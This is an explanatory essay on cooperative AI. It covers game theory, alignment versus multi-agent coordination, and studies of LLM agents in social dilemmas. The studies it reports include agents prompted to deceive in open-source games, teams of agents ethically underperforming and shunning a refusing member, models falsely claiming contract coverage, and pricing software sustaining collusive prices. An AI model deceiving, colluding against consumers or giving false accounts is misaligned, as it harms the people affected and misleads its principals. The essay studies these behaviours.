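# Cooperative AI: Making AI Systems That Cooperate Well with Humans and Each Other

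## What cooperative AI is and why aligning each system may not be enough

Cooperative AI is a research field that tries to help individuals, whether people or machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The definition comes from Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda that authors from DeepMind, Oxford and the University of Waterloo wrote for a machine learning workshop. The definition covers translation software that helps two people reach a deal, a self-driving car facing a pushy human driver at a junction, and two self-driving cars that both want the same gap in traffic. GovAI reports that the paper led to the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation to fund work on these problems.

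*Cooperative AI* (Tilli, 2024), a beginner's guide by a member of the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff, lists six descriptions of the field and concludes that its researchers have not yet agreed on one. The foundation's *What is Cooperative AI?*, the opening unit of its curriculum, refers to improving the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. Tilli takes that phrase to mean an agent's ability to reach its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, with many kinds of partner and in many settings. Dafoe and colleagues wanted a narrower concept than "trustworthy" or "beneficial" AI. An advantage of using joint welfare is that it is fairly clear what would count as an improvement once the agents and the situation are specified.

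Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, teaches cooperative AI in his machine learning (ML) course, Introduction to ML Safety. The course's *Schedule* lists it as lecture 18, the last of three on systemic safety, which means reducing risk by improving the social and technical setting in which people use AI. The other two lectures cover better decision-making and cyberdefence. Lecture 18 starts with standard game theory (Nash equilibria, dominant strategies, the stag hunt, Pareto improvements), then covers mechanisms for cooperation, morality as a form of cooperation, cooperative dispositions, and "collusion externalities", the risk that research on cooperation also makes collusion easier. Hendrycks later included this material in a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). Its chapter *Collective Action Problems* starts from the claim that making individual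 AI systems reliable will not remove all the risks from AI.

### Three small games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff for each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number representing how much the player values that outcome, counting everything the player cares about. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate their agenda with several two-player games in which each player has two options, and three of these games are classics. Where the players choose differently, the table gives the cooperator's payoff first.

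| Game | To cooperate is to | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | keep faith with the other player | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |
| Stag Hunt | hunt stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken | swerve | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |

With these payoffs, the games differ only when one player cooperates and the other does not.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose opponent cooperates gets 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. A player whose opponent defects gets 0 by defecting and −0.5 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, one that is best for a player whatever the others do. If both players reason this way, they both defect and get 0 each. Mutual cooperation would give them 1 each, so moving to it would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. But a player who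 switches to cooperation alone drops from 0 to −0.5. Mutual defection is thus a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, and it is the only one in this game.

Both players know all the payoffs, and each chooses what is best for itself, without malice toward the other. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, a case in which each agent's best choice for itself leaves the group worse off. *Game Theory*, a section of Hendrycks's textbook, uses social dilemmas to explain how a race to build AI could continue even if every racer agreed that it risked catastrophe. Repeated play or a binding promise can change the result, but this game is played only once and has no binding promises.

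The Stag Hunt has no dominant strategy. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Hare always pays 0. Stag pays 1 if the partner also hunts stag and −1.2 if not. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium and so is both hunting hare, and the players agree on which is better. What holds them back is doubt about each other. If *p* is the probability that the partner hunts stag, then going for stag is worth

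*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1.2) = 2.2*p* − 1.2,

which beats the hare's 0 only when *p* is above 6/11, or about 55%. A hunter who thinks the partner might as easily do one as the other should therefore settle for hare. How much trust the game demands depends on how badly a lone stag hunter fares. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, gives the game gentler payoffs (3 each for stag, 0 for the lone stag hunter, 2 for a lone hare hunter and 1 each for hare), and with those the threshold falls to exactly one half.

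In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. In two of the game's equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. In a third, both choose at random. With these payoffs, each goes straight half the time, so they crash in a quarter of their meetings and average 0.75 each, less than the 1 each would get if both swerved. Talking may not help, since a driver who hears "I am going straight" has reason to pretend not to have heard. A driver who could credibly commit to going straight would get 1.5, because the other would then do better to swerve.

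All three are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Such games are the norm. Dafoe and colleagues point out that there are 144 distinct games with two players and two options each, counting only differences in how the players rank the outcomes, and that in the overwhelming majority the players have some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always gives some pair a reason to work together, even if only against the third.

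### Vertical and horizontal coordination

An AI agent usually acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Alignment is the work of making the agent pursue what its principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" coordination problem, in which the human's wishes take priority and the machine should follow them. An email assistant that misreads its owner's wishes has this problem. If alignment succeeds, the human and the machine have the same interests, which makes them an edge case among cooperation problems. "Horizontal" coordination involves two or more principals, each of whose preferences ought to count. For example, two email assistants may understand their owners perfectly and still be unable to settle a dispute between them.

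Cooperative AI is mainly about the horizontal kind. It takes the agents' basic preferences as given and looks for outcomes that serve them all better, so it focuses on bargaining, trust and credible promises, while alignment research focuses on control. Tilli likewise says that aligning one system to one set of values is not cooperative AI, though alignment work is often relevant to it.

The field also differs from multi-agent research, the much older study of how several artificial agents interact. The most famous results in multi-agent research came from chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so there is no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues used a rough method, sorting citations by keyword, to check whether the wider literature also leaned towards conflict. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and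 reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. Cooperative AI was meant to direct AI research towards social dilemmas and bring it closer to the work of the biologists, economists and political scientists who already study them.

### Why aligned systems can still produce a bad outcome

The case for treating the horizontal problem as a safety problem has four premises.

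1. Many AI systems will act in the same world, for principals whose interests partly conflict.
2. Alignment makes each system pursue what its own principal intends, so the conflicts between principals carry over to the systems.
3. In some games, when every player makes the best choice for its own goals, all of them end up with less than they could have had.
4. Capable systems will tend to make those choices unless something changes their options, their incentives or what they expect of each other.

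If all four hold, then success in aligning every single system does not guarantee a good joint outcome.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds, each managed by an AI and each with $10,000 to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaner streets in its own town at 3 units per dollar. Suppose neither cares about the other town's streets. If both pay for street cleaning, each fund gets 30,000 units. If both give to climate work, each gets 40,000, because each also benefits from the other's gift. But if one cleans its own streets while the other gives to climate work, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, two managers that are perfectly aligned with their own funds will both clean streets, and each fund will get 10,000 fewer units than if both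 had given to climate work.

One could object to the second premise by arguing that all the systems should be aligned with humanity as a whole, which would leave no rival principals. Conitzer and Oesterheld give a second example for this case. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and humanity cares only about this overall quality. Each agent gets one unit of payoff per level of overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower level, 2 if the two tied, and nothing if it picked the higher level.

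If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10 and leaves its partner with 6. The same incentive exists at every tie above 0, because going one step lower reduces quality by one and raises the bonus by two. The agents keep undercutting each other until both choose 0. Each then gets 2 instead of 9, and humanity gets 0 instead of 7 because the service is worthless. Neither agent can do better by changing its choice alone, since raising one part leaves the overall quality at 0 and gives up the bonus. Game theorists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma, and its only equilibrium is zero quality from both agents.

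A bonus of 4 on a seven-point scale is more than a slight bias, so "almost perfectly aligned" may sound generous. Conitzer and Oesterheld reply that adding quality levels can bring the alignment as close to perfect as one likes. If quality runs from 0 to 1,000 with the same bonus, an agent's payoff is still never more than 4 away from humanity's, undercutting still gains 1 at every step, and the only equilibrium is still 0. With a bonus below 2 and quality still in whole steps, undercutting would lower an agent's payoff, so two agents at the top level would have no reason to lower their quality. Near-alignment is therefore dangerous when agents can lower their effort in steps that are small compared with the bonus for doing so. If the agents' goals were identical, they would have no temptation to undercut, though they could still fail to settle on the same plan.

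The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Both funds would prefer the outcome worth 40,000, so a capable manager aligned with either fund has good reason to look for a deal, and general intelligence may bring the skill to find one. On the other side, Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that typical learning algorithms that use only the learner's own payoff would slide to zero in the quality game. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against relying on greater capability to eventually produce cooperation. Developers train models on fixed text and against frozen reward models, then score them on fixed tests. None of these react to what the model does, whereas people, institutions and other AI systems do. The harder a system exploits a pattern in their past behaviour, the faster they abandon that pattern.

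The paper's example is a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation services make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users, and the restaurants' own AI systems overbook in response. Every system does its job well, yet fully booked restaurants stand half empty and hundreds of people go without dinner. Because this is an invented scenario in a position paper, it leaves open how well the most capable agents would bargain if their principals told them to. But it does give a good reason not to infer skill at cooperation from high scores on tests in which no other agent reacts to what the system does.

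The conclusion is also only that good outcomes are not guaranteed, not that aligned systems will usually produce bad outcomes together. In July 2026 a reader asked Tilli what guarantees that a superintelligence would behave like the rational agent of game theory. Tilli doubted that any such guarantee exists, but replied that even a system that is rational and individually aligned does not guarantee a good outcome.

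Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems that behave well alone also behave well in groups. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a business problem drawn from an enforcement action by a US federal agency. One was to raise a regional bank's profits, based on the case of Countrywide, a lender that had raised its own through discriminatory lending. A grading model scored the proposals for business value and for adherence to principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic trains its models to follow.

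Teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents led by 2.92 points on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the lead came from refusals, which earned perfect ethics scores and were more common among single agents. Without refusals, the lead was still 2.27 points. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin found the same gap. Transcripts suggest that the gap arose because agents working on a narrow piece of the problem overlooked the ethical limits on the whole, and because when one agent refused to take part, the other agents stopped emailing it.

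This is good evidence that tests on a single model can miss how a team of its copies will behave. Shen and colleagues found realistic cases of this gap but do not claim that every model has it. Their study also doesn't show how agents acting for rival principals behave, because the agents in each team shared one goal. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites this study and several others in which groups of agents behaved worse than their members' training or goals would suggest, but concedes that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments are consistent with the argument, but the claim that perfectly aligned agents can produce a bad joint outcome still depends on the games.

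### What AI adds to the economics of games

Economists have long studied cooperation failures of this sort. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review by an oil and gas engineer who was an early student of Hendrycks's course, questions why AI would offer more insight into game-theoretic problems than economists already do, and finds the link between cooperative AI and ML safety unclear. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, responded within the post to many of the reviewer's other criticisms, but not to this one.

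The second complaint is easier to answer. If aligning each system does not guarantee a good joint outcome, then a safety programme that examines systems one at a time has a gap, and Shen and colleagues have measured one form of it. The reviewer partly concedes this by praising the same lecture for its relevance to "multipolar" failures, which are disasters caused by interactions among many powerful systems.

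The reviewer has a point about economics. The equilibrium concepts in the lecture are standard, and Dafoe and colleagues describe the field as a bet that AI researchers and researchers in the existing sciences of cooperation will learn useful things from each other. The best reply is that an economist mostly has to take people as they are and work on the rules around them, whereas an AI developer decides how the agent itself will reason and what others can find out about it.

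Conitzer and Oesterheld name two important differences between software agents and people. First, software agents can be copies of one another, so an AI may face a Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. It could reason that it should cooperate, because its copy will probably make the same choice, or that it should defect, because its choice does not cause the copy's. Philosophers have debated this for decades, but hardly anyone has had to act on the answer. Second, software agents can read each other's code, while human fund managers cannot open themselves to inspection in this way. If the two charitable funds ran open-source managers, each could install a program that gives to climate work only when the other fund's program is identical to its own. Neither fund would gain by switching programs, because the other fund's program would then pay for street cleaning instead. The outcome worth 40,000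 to each fund therefore becomes an equilibrium even when the game is played only once.

The arrangement is fragile because a harmless difference between the two programs is enough to break it. Conitzer and Oesterheld also acknowledge that the philosophical literature gives little guidance on how to build a learning agent that would cooperate with its copy. In 2023, they could cite only preliminary work on that question.

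## Four capabilities that cooperation requires

Matching programs let the two charitable funds cooperate when neither could otherwise trust the other's promise. Cooperation also fails for other reasons, and Dafoe and colleagues group the remedies into four cooperative capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. These are skills or tools that enable agents to reach joint gains.

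### Understanding

Two agents can miss an outcome that both prefer because one does not know what the other wants. Dafoe and colleagues show this with a one-sided assurance game in which two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers problem C whatever Row does. Row likes both problems equally but wants to work on the same one as Column. The table gives Row's payoff first.

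| | Column picks C | Column picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row picks D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

If Row knows Column's preferences, Row can predict that Column will pick C, and both get 1. If Row instead thinks Column is equally likely to pick either problem, picking C is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.45 to Row, and picking D is worth 0.5. Row picks D, Column picks C, and they end up with 0 and 0.5. Neither has a reason to cheat, and Row could have avoided this loss by knowing Column's preferences.

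More understanding can also destroy cooperation. Suppose two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. Both defect in the tenth round because there are no later rounds for their choices to affect. Since nothing they do in the ninth round can change the tenth, they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who cooperated throughout would get 10 each, while players who follow this reasoning get 0. The argument works only if each player knows the length of the game, knows that the other knows it, and so on for about as many levels as there are rounds. Dafoe and colleagues point out that with fewer levels, it cannot eliminate cooperation completely. They also cite evidence that people give more to a common pot when they have to decide quickly.

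### Communication

In the Stag Hunt, both players know all the payoffs but not what the other will do. Talking can fix this. If one hunter announces "Stag" and the other believes it, the listener does best to hunt stag, and the speaker then does best to keep their word. A speaker who plans to hunt hare has no motive to lie, because hunting hare yields 0 whatever the partner does.

That last condition can easily fail. In the gentler version of the game described earlier, a hare hunter gets 2 if the partner goes for the stag and 1 if the partner hunts hare too. Someone who plans to hunt hare therefore wants the partner to go for the stag, and has a reason to announce "Stag". The problem is worse in Chicken. A driver who plans to go straight wants the other to swerve. So does a driver who plans to swerve, because they get 1 if the other also swerves and only 0.5 if not. Both kinds of driver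 would announce "Straight", so the listener learns nothing from the announcement.

One remedy is a costly signal, an action that would take too much effort or money to fake. The standard example is a good grade in a hard course, which is evidence of ability because a weak student would struggle to get it. The drawback is that honest people have to spend the effort or money too.

Another remedy is to design the rules so that people do best by being honest. Suppose three flatmates want the heating at 18, 20 and 23 degrees. If they set it to the average of the temperatures they ask for, the one who wants 23 can claim to want 30 and raise the result from 20.3 to 22.7. If they use the median (the middle value), the result stays at 20 despite that claim. The one who wants 18 could change the median only by asking for more than 20, which would make the room even warmer. Dafoe and colleagues list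 median rules among the known mechanisms that reward truthful reports, but such mechanisms exist only where preferences have a suitable structure. The median rule requires that each person has a favourite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it.

Researchers have tested "cheap talk", messages that don't change the payoffs and bind no one, on language models. In a pilot study in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), one-word messages raised the cooperation rate from 0% to 96.7% in a four-player Stag Hunt among four different models. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran 19,200 ten-round matches between copies of four small models. The games included the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a relative of Chicken. Without messages, the models changed their action from one round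 to the next 63.8% of the time. With a one-sentence message before each round, they did so 18.9% of the time and earned more.

The gains also appeared in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a self-interested player has no reason to keep a promise or be swayed by one. Two of the four models had been switching actions on almost every round, even in a game where one action was always better. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from making erratic models more consistent rather than from solving the strategic problem.

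### Commitment

Talking doesn't help the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they already know everything relevant and each gains by breaking any agreement. To cooperate, they need a commitment device, which is anything that binds an agent to a promise or threat by changing its incentives or options. A general who burns the boats removes the option of retreat, and a company that signs a contract makes it expensive to back out.

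Commitments can be unilateral, made by one agent alone, or multilateral, like a contract that takes effect only when all parties sign. They can also be unconditional or depend on what others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't give the other player a reason to cooperate, because they can defect and get 1.5, leaving the one who promised with −0.5. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does removes that option. The other player now gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so a purely selfish player will cooperate.

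Conditional commitments are harder to make alone, because the commitment device has to detect what others do and respond. Some US states have attempted one through a compact, each pledging to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states make the same pledge.

Commitment can backfire in Chicken, where the first driver to commit to going straight has an advantage. If both drivers lock their steering wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve and get 0.5, so they crash. The power to commit also makes threats credible, as well as promises.

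A badly written commitment can do harm even when both sides mean well. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six language models each play a board game against a copy of itself. Players use coloured chips to cross coloured squares, and on 20 of the boards neither player can reach the goal without chips of the other's colour. Players could promise to use their chips for each other's moves, but nothing forced them to keep those promises.

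On those boards, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract. This rose to 79% when they first negotiated a contract and software carried out the transfers, but fell to 46% when the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each turn. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed two, so the players still had to trade for the rest. They made fewer than half as many offers under the ordinary-language contracts as under those carried out by software. Models that turned down a trade usually gave the reason that the contract already covered them, which was often false.

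### Agents that read each other's code

Even when two agents move at the same time, one could promise to cooperate only if the other does, and keep that promise by examining how the other will decide. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's code as input and then chooses the player's move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

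The charitable funds' programs, each of which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, form such an equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea through four works, from 1984 to the 2004 paper in which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium. Even a harmless difference between the programs, such as an extra comment in the code, breaks the arrangement, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out.

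*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) offers a sturdier design, in which programs reason about what each other will do and do not need to match. A later version, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, because a sound proof system never proves that a defector will cooperate.

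Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each is waiting for proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find that proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by the theorem it can also prove the statement, and both programs then find the proof.

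Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also call full transparency a strong assumption. In practice, an agent may be able to question another agent but not see its internals, or may know only which company made it.

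A language model can get around this by writing a short, readable program that plays on its behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first checked whether models understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 88% correctly when the researchers hid the strategies' names and comments, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

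Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs for ten successive matches. Before each rewrite, the agents saw their opponent's last program. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The honest agents lost something to the others, but not much. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

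After the first match, the programs relied much less on the opponent's code and more on its past moves. Each match in the Prisoner's Dilemma also lasted ten rounds, long enough for players to reward and punish one another. The study is good evidence that models can understand strategic code, but weaker evidence that reading code made them cooperate.

### Institutions

People also rely on institutions to cooperate with strangers whose intentions they cannot inspect. Dafoe and colleagues use "institution" broadly, to mean a convention, norm or formal rule that shapes how agents interact. Driving on the left is a convention, and nobody gains by breaking it alone. A norm adds informal punishment, such as disapproval. A formal rule can change the payoffs directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player 0.5 whatever the other does, so a reliable fine of more than 0.5 makes cooperation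 the dominant strategy.

Repetition can do the same job without a court. Suppose two players meet in the Prisoner's Dilemma again and again, with no known last round. Each values a payoff in the next round at *d* times the same payoff now, where *d*, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Both follow the rule "cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever". A player who always cooperates gets 1 in every round, which is worth

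1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*).

A player who defects gets 1.5 at once and at most 0 in every later round, for a total of at most 1.5. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when 1/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1.5, which means *d* ≥ 1/3. The threat is credible because, once both are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone.

Under permanent punishment, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, also sustains cooperation with these payoffs when *d* is at least 1/3, and it lets a defector make amends. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting. Each then alternates between 1.5 and −0.5, averaging 0.5 per round instead of 1.

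Reputation extends the idea to people who meet only once, because someone who cheats one partner may lose the next partner's cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with other arrangements. They put six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, through four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is what the models would get if they all defected and 1 is what they would get if they all cooperated.

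| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partners, with each partner's recent moves shown | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of earlier partners added | 0.23 |
| A mediator to whom players can hand over their choice | 0.70 |
| A contract that sets payments between players | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that every arrangement in the table except the single game can support full cooperation in equilibrium, so the differences in results come from how the models behaved. Reputation worked worst, and giving the models more information about the past made the results even worse. The models even cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, which defeats the purpose of a reputation. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all the arrangements, so even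 under good rules, the players still have to settle on the better outcome.

### Testing agents in unfamiliar situations

Real disputes rarely come with a payoff table, and an agent may need several of the capabilities at once. The Concordia Contest, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, tested agents in situations described in words. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 25 teams all used the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, and competed on the code around it, such as its memory and planning steps. Their agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, and negotiated an alliance between two villages under threat from raiders. The fifth setting was a reality show made up of games such as Chicken and the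 Stag Hunt.

The final round tested agents with unfamiliar partners in 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the organisers' simple baseline agent in their skill at persuasion.

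The average is weak evidence of what stronger models could do. Gemma 2 9B sometimes produced irrelevant text, and several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to those scenarios. The pattern of weaknesses is more informative, because the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills it required before the contest began.

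High scores would also need careful interpretation, because an agent may cooperate out of habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) placed language models in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss, and scripted the other players so that any contribution was wasted. The best response was to give nothing, but none of the models did that, and two kept giving after the outcome was settled. Such models look cooperative in ordinary play, but a deployed agent with this habit would waste its principal's money, and a rival could exploit it.

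These games also don't show how agents would fare among people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with human results. Ten formed shared conventions as people do. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where studies find that people cooperate 20–50% of the time, every model either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated.

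The test agents were also given their goals, usually as points, whereas a deployed agent has to work out what its principal wants while the other side may be hiding its own preferences. Tewolde and colleagues leave open how well their arrangements would hold up against fine-tuned or purpose-built agents, which a company with money at stake is likely to use.

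## Miscoordination, conflict and collusion among AI agents

Cooperation among AI agents is sometimes harmful. If rival shops' pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, customers pay more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents share the same goals and whether they should be cooperating. The table shows what can go wrong in each case.

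| | They should cooperate, but fail to | They should not cooperate, but do |
|---|---|---|
| Same goals | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| Partly different goals | Conflict | Collusion |

Miscoordination is when agents that share a goal fail to cooperate, and conflict is when agents with different goals do. Conflict covers any outcome of a mixed-motive game in which some agents could have done better without others doing worse, so it includes war but also overfishing, which needs no hostility. Collusion is cooperation among some agents that harms others or undermines competition meant to protect them.

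Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. But greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' own goals give them a reason to cause the bad outcome.

### A hard case: petrol prices

In 2017, German petrol stations began widely using software that adjusts prices in response to data such as past prices, the weather and competitors' prices. A study that Hammond and colleagues cite found that adopting the software raised margins over the wholesale price by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. Such software can reach high prices without exchanging messages, just by reacting to competitors' prices.

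The owners have different goals, since each wants the others' customers, but all of them gain if prices stay high. Whether they should cooperate depends on whose welfare counts, and someone has to decide that before the two questions can be used to classify the case. The owners could call a price war conflict, because each would earn less than it could have, while drivers would see competition working as it should. Hammond and colleagues side with the drivers and classify the owners' cooperation as collusion.

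It is also unclear whether the programs cooperated at all. Collusion usually means secret, often illegal cooperation, whereas pricing software may have no intent to collude and may fall outside existing law. High prices alone do not prove cooperation. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million, which almost certainly helped neither seller. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) also cites research suggesting that some apparent collusion comes from learning algorithms that have explored too few alternatives.

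One test would be to make a single station cut its price and watch the others. If they retaliate until its gain disappears, the high price is an equilibrium of a repeated game, sustained by the threat of retaliation. If the station simply earns more, the programs had not yet found the more profitable, lower price. Drivers pay too much in both cases, but smarter software would correct the mistake in the second case, while in the first it might make the equilibrium more stable.

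### Miscoordination on the road

Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5, each driving a simulated car on a two-lane road as an ambulance approached from behind. They trained one copy on US rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which they described as requiring drivers to pull over to the left. A separate model described the scene to both copies, and each chose a move, such as changing lane or keeping its speed. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the two moves blocked the ambulance.

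Both agents in the specially trained pair had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and each had learned a good convention, but the pair failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%). A pair without the special training failed in 2 of 40 (5%). Two drivers who picked sides at random would clash about half the time, so the specially trained pair did worse than chance.

The experiment is deliberately simple. The cars couldn't communicate, and a single message would probably have been enough, because neither had any reason to lie about which way it was going. Real cars would also know which country they were in. The result matters most when agents from different developers meet without warning and have no time to communicate. More capable models may also have this problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no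 sacrifice.

### Conflict over a shared resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

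Suppose the lake is full and one agent takes 11 tons instead of 10. The remaining 49 tons grow to 98, so the group must cut its next catch from 50 tons to 48 to refill the lake. If the five agents share this cut equally, the greedy agent gains 1 ton and then loses 0.4, while the group as a whole has a net loss of 1 ton. Every agent has the same temptation, which makes this a social dilemma.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. Adding one selfish newcomer to an established group lowered GPT-4o's success rate to 33.3%. Agents overused the resource 21% less when they could talk to each other.

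These models are now old, and some of their failures came from poor reasoning. Many could not work out the long-term effects of their catches, and they did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. These failures count as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition. Better reasoning could fix them, but it would not remove the 0.6 tons that the greedy agent gains.

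*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in larger groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three 20-round games and turned them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. In the shared-resource game, each player either harvests with restraint or takes twice as much. If everyone takes the larger amount from a full stock, the resource is used up and can't grow back.

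The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an agent. Users tended to copy the model and instructions of others whose agents earned more. The table shows the agents' total payoff after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best possible).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
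| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |

Group size matters partly because the common fund doubles whatever the players pay in and splits the total equally. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing nearly doubles. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperative agents, which do so well that other users copy them. Large groups are almost never entirely cooperative.

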